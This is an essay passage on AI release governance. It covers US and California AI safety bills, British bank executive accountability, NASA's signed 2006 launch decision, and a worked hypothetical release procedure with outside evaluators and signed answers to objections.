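A Senate draft would go further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Anthropic has also circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) explains that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that wording was imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

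A drug company must convince a regulator that its product is safe enough to sell, but under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous, using evidence that the developer mostly holds. This burden of proof would protect companies from an official who blocks a model for political reasons. It would also make it very hard to stop a launch in time, since outside evaluators with good access have struggled to determine how capable the newest models are.

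California is moving towards more state control. In September 2026 it passed two laws, one creating a framework for independent organisations that verify AI models and the other a register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). These should make auditors easier to find and compare. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended requiring companies to use auditors. The state would set minimum standards, independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised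 to move quickly on legislation in January.

Two bills followed on December 7. Under AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan summarizes in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research. A developer could no longer choose its evaluators or ask them to leave. It would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, not just before releasing it. Bauer-Kahan notes that it is unclear whether even the Hugging Face attack met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. AB 1 would cover such incidents and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

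The other bill, from state senator Josh Becker, would make leading developers publish monthly reports on their most advanced models. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also limit the share of computing power companies could use for AI that builds more capable AI, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker expects the bill to apply to five companies, but has not named them or worked out what the evaluation would cost.

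If Congress overrides state laws, much of this could disappear before anyone learns whether it works. Neither California bill is described as making a particular executive personally accountable for a release, an approach British banking has tried.

### Personal accountability in British banks

In 2013 a parliamentary commission found that top British bankers had escaped blame for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the senior managers regime, which began in March 2016. Regulators must approve the people who hold the most senior jobs. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of these responsibilities so that no important area is left out. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if they can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps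 to prevent it. Before the regime began, the government dropped a plan to make managers prove that they had taken such steps.

In the case most like a model release, the bank TSB moved 5.2 million customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many people could not use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023, they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank properly supervised the supplier running the system. Abarca had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. An AI executive who accepts a safety team's summary without asking how the team tested the model could make the same mistake.

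In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague. The case is a useful precedent for AI companies because regulators penalised the executive personally, not just the bank, for interfering with a whistleblowing process.

Such penalties have been rare. Supporters say the regime works mostly by making managers careful, and about 95% of the firms that the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed for its 2020 evaluation said it had improved behaviour. But the regulator was judging its own policy, and the firms had reason to please it. British banks also had to hold more capital and defer more of their managers' bonuses in the same period, so the effect of the regime is hard to isolate, and nobody has shown that it prevented a bank failure.

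The regime does take time and money. In July 2025 the British government proposed halving its administrative burden, partly because banks had complained about slow approvals. A frontier developer has far fewer senior managers than the whole British banking industry, so the paperwork would be manageable. The penalties would need more thought, because a fine the size of Abarca's would mean very little to an AI executive with shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A ban from senior jobs in the industry might matter more to them.

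The regime's most useful idea for AI is the written statement of responsibilities. It makes ignorance a poor excuse, because the manager has agreed beforehand to find out. The statement can also make one manager a scapegoat for a decision the whole board supported, but that is harder when there is a record of what each person knew and advised at the time.

### A signed answer to each objection

NASA made such a record before a space shuttle launch in July 2006. Three years earlier, foam falling from a fuel tank had fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*, and NASA had not yet redesigned one part of the tank that could still shed foam. At the formal review, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the launch on the record. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and publicly explained why. If foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the International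 Space Station until a rescue, so Griffin thought the danger was mainly to the vehicle. The two objectors accepted that reasoning about the crew and did not appeal. The shuttle's safe return does not prove the decision was right, but anyone could see who had made it, who had disagreed and why.

A similar record for an AI model would not have to be long. It would include:

- what the company is releasing, to whom, and which safer options it considered;
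- each serious objection, in the objector's own words, with the evidence for it;
- the executive's answer to each, and what new evidence would change that answer;
- a probability for each of the main harms over the next year;
- the conditions under which the company will restrict or withdraw the model;
- the executive's signature and the date.

Executives should not choose which objections count as serious, because they would answer only the easy ones. An outside evaluator, an internal investigator or a member of the safety board could each add an objection to the list of serious objections. The objector would get a copy of the executives' answer and could add a short reply, but could not reopen the decision.

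The company's lawyers would probably dislike this. A signed admission that a model might help someone attack a hospital would be powerful evidence in court if someone did so. The lawyers might persuade the executive to give answers too vague to be proved wrong. Stating probabilities helps prevent this, because "we expect a 10% chance" can be checked against outcomes, unlike "we consider the risk acceptable". A law could also treat a full and honest record as evidence that the executive had taken reasonable steps, so that keeping one would reduce the executive's legal risk.

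### One release from start to finish

A hypothetical developer, Alder, has a new model that finds and repairs security flaws in old software. Hospitals badly want it, and attackers would want it too, to break into hospital computer systems. Each step in the table has been tried somewhere or proposed in detail, but no developer is known to have combined them all.

| Step | When | Who takes part | What they see | Who answers, and for what |
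|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public deliberation on acceptable risk | Once a year, before any particular release | About 500 randomly chosen people | A balanced briefing, with no secrets | The board, for adopting the limit or explaining why not |
| Open call for hazards | Days 1–14 | Staff, specialists and anyone else who wants to | A plain description of the model and its expected users | The risk officer, for each hazard set aside |
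| Outside tests | Days 8–35 | Two evaluation organisations | The model with and without safeguards, and the full evidence | The evaluators, for their methods and conclusions |
| Route for dissent | Throughout | Any employee or contractor | Whatever they know from their work | An investigator outside the project, for a finding within five days |
| Signed decision | Days 36–45 | The chief executive, then the directors | The whole file | The chief executive, for the release |
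| Comparison with what happened | After six and twelve months | Evaluators, staff and the original objectors | The signed record and the incident reports | The chief executive, to the board and the public |

The previous spring, a citizens' panel spent several weekends deciding how much risk to hospitals it would accept from any new model. It set a limit of one serious hospital shutdown a year for each release, based on the evaluators' best estimate. The chief executive may exceed the limit only if the board agrees and the evaluators expect the model to prevent more shutdowns than it causes. The estimate is the weak point, because nobody can calculate it precisely and a company under pressure could look for an evaluator who tends to give low numbers. Alder therefore has to use the higher of its two evaluators' estimates.

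The open call brings in 900 suggestions. Software groups the duplicates, a person checks the groups, and 340 suggestions remain. Staff spend 15 minutes on each, then two more hours on each of the 60 that look plausible. This takes 205 hours, or a little over a week for four people. In one of the plausible suggestions, a hospital technician warns that installing a repair could restart a computer that controls patients' drug pumps. None of Alder's engineers had thought of that. The technician would not have raised it if Alder's description had omitted that the model can install repairs by itself, so the evaluators check the description before Alder publishes it.

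During the outside tests, evaluators pretend to be hospital staff and ask for help that would serve an attacker. The model gives them a working attack in six of 200 attempts, or 3%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. The evaluators' higher estimate is two serious shutdowns a year if Alder releases the model to everyone, and 0.3 if only hospitals with confirmed identities can use it. They cannot yet say whether the model would prevent more shutdowns than it caused, so the exception does not apply. Alder may black out the attacks in the published report, but it cannot cancel the report under its contract.

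On day 30 an engineer uses the route for dissent to report that the team watching for misuse works only during office hours in California, and that her manager told her to raise the problem after the launch. The investigator checks the staff rota, finds that she is right and adds her objection to the file. This step would have failed if she had been too frightened to write, which a schedule can't prevent.

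The chief executive now has three serious objections to answer. She accepts the technician's objection, so the model will need a person's approval before it repairs anything connected to a patient. She limits the release to confirmed hospitals because of the disguised requests, and postpones the launch by ten days so that Alder can staff a night shift. One evaluator adds a fourth objection, that small hospitals lack the skill to supervise the model and should not get it yet. The chief executive rejects it, writing that small hospitals have the oldest computers and the most to gain, and that she will reconsider if more than 2% of their repairs go wrong in the first month. The directors have three days to question her answers. They let the release go ahead, and she signs.

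Without the postponement, the procedure takes 45 days, compared with 27 for Astra from public warning to release. But a developer has to test its model and build safeguards anyway, and much of Alder's work happens at the same time, so the added delay might be two or three weeks, mostly from the open call and the written answers. A small update to an existing model could skip the open call if both evaluators agreed that it added no important new ability. Any of several named people could stop a release at once, without going through these steps.

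A year later, the evaluators compare the record with what happened. Suppose the chief executive had given each of 20 fairly ordinary harms a 10% chance. About two should have occurred, but six did. If the harms were unrelated, accurate forecasts would be followed by six or more only about 1% of the time, so Alder was probably too optimistic. The board can then ask why and adjust her pay or her job. It would still learn almost nothing about how well she forecasts rare catastrophes.

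The procedure could still start too late if Alder's engineers had already been using the model for months. Alder should therefore open the file, and hold a shorter open call among staff, when it first wants to use the model internally. Alder's chief executive could also abandon the arrangement the first time a rival launched early. Her board could object, but nobody outside the company could make her keep the evaluators or the signed record unless a law required them.
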